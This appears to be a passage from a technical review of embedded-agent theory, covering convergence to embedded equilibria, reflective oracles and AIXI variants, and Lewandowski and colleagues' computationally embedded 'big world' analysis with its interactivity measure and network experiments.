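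The main convergence theorem says that for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are, with probability greater than 1 - ε, playing a subjective embedded equilibrium in which each agent's predictions are within ε of the truth. It has these assumptions:

- The agents play the same game infinitely many times.
- Every agent sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs.
- Every agent's mixture has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty.
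- Every agent follows a policy that is exactly best by its own mixture.

If the agents' beliefs about themselves and each other are not linked, they approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993. If they all start with the same mixture, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they use a single shared distribution over possible universes to evaluate the actions that none of them takes. That distribution might reflect the fact that the agents are relatives or copies, but the theory does not specify what it is.

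The results are weaker when agents also have to learn their payoffs and cannot see everything the others do. The agents converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that accounts for their private information, but this concept rules out almost nothing. The paper proves that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent that is certain that changing its behaviour would lead to disaster will never change it, and so will never learn that it was wrong. The paper concludes that such agents need to explore more actively, but leaves open how to design this exploration for linked beliefs.

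In this setting, agents that predict their own actions are also harder to distinguish from ordinary agents. A standard Bayesian agent could believe that its environment copies its actions, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example. In the repeated game above, it would then cooperate with its twin under almost the same condition on α. It would wrongly think that its cooperation made the twin cooperate, but its behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

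### What unlimited computation buys

The convergence theorem doesn't require the agents to consider every possible program. In a small game like the twins' dilemma, a hand-built set of hypotheses can provide the grain of truth. Covering all computable universes, including ones that contain other agents of the same kind, requires an oracle. The paper gives two constructions. One extends reflective oracles to universes. The other, the *reflective universal inductor*, is an oracle that programs can consult about the agent's own predictive mixture, which averages over programs that consult the oracle.

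The second construction leaves out the probability of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle may assign that probability arbitrarily. But the second construction requires all agents to use the same prior. It also limits how many queries a program can make per step, so agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither construction is an algorithm that a computer could finish running.

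Reflective AIXI, joint AIXI and Self-AIXI with universal mixtures likewise assume unlimited computation, as does exact planning over an infinite future. The paper proves a similar convergence result for approximate planners, but only if their planning horizon grows without limit and their errors shrink to zero. It proves no such result for an agent with a fixed amount of computation unless further conditions hold, including the sensibly off-policy condition.

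### An agent computed by its environment

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start with the limits of an agent smaller than its world. The big world hypothesis holds that such an agent should keep adapting because it cannot learn a final solution. Other researchers had imposed limits on memory or computing power by hand, but Lewandowski and colleagues derive the agent's limits from the fact that the environment computes the agent.

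A *universal-local environment* can simulate any algorithm, and each part of it changes by the same rule, which depends only on the part's finite neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, for example, the five-by-five block around a cell determines the cell's state two steps later.

An *embedded automaton* occupies a finite region of such a world. It has an input x, an output y and an internal state θ, and follows two rules:

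y = π(x; θ) and θ′ = u(x; θ).

The world's own law implements both rules. If the input region contains everything outside θ that can affect θ's next state, the automaton is equivalent to an agent in a partially observed Markov decision process. Once a modeller has marked out the automaton's region, the proof recovers the interface that a decision process assumes.

This region is finite, so the automaton's capacity is too. With ten on-off cells, it has 1,024 possible internal states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must start repeating within 1,024 steps. Its world has no such limit, so an agent of this size cannot in general meet the grain-of-truth condition by including the true universe among its hypotheses and computing what each one predicts.

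Lewandowski and colleagues propose *interactivity* as a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting. Let K(b) be the length of the shortest program that produces b, where b is the agent's next stretch of inputs and outputs. Interactivity is

I = K(b) - K(b | past inputs and outputs).

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because both terms are small. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that this measures a capability for continual adaptation is speculative. A machine that keeps repeating the same 1,000 random bits would score about 1,000 after the first pass, although it does not adapt to anything.

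They also argue that an agent's maximum interactivity rises with its capacity and cannot exceed that capacity by more than a constant. The argument for the upper limit assumes that the agent generates all the behaviour being measured. This is true of an agent that observes only its own actions, but the measure also counts inputs from the environment as behaviour. If the environment kept repeating 1,000 random bits, even a tiny agent that ignored them would score about 1,000.

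No program can compute K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One predictor stays frozen, and another keeps learning as the agent acts. The score is the frozen predictor's total squared error minus the learning predictor's. If these are 12 and 5 over the next ten steps, the score is 7. An agent whose predictor stops learning therefore scores zero. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent whose policy stops changing does worse, because a fixed policy eventually becomes predictable even to a frozen predictor.

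In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear policies, both neural networks with several layers. The agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and the predictor was linear. The linear networks sustained a high score and produced actions resembling a slowly changing wave. The nonlinear networks, which used the common ReLU function, fell to a low score and produced actions without a predictable pattern. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped much more.

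Lewandowski and colleagues note that unstable training could explain some of the nonlinear networks' failure, because the method computes gradients through ten future steps of networks with up to four layers, giving an effective depth of up to 40. The experiments test whether ordinary learning algorithms can keep up with behaviour they generate themselves. They do not place an agent inside a universal-local environment, so the claim that a world limits the agents it computes rests on the proofs.
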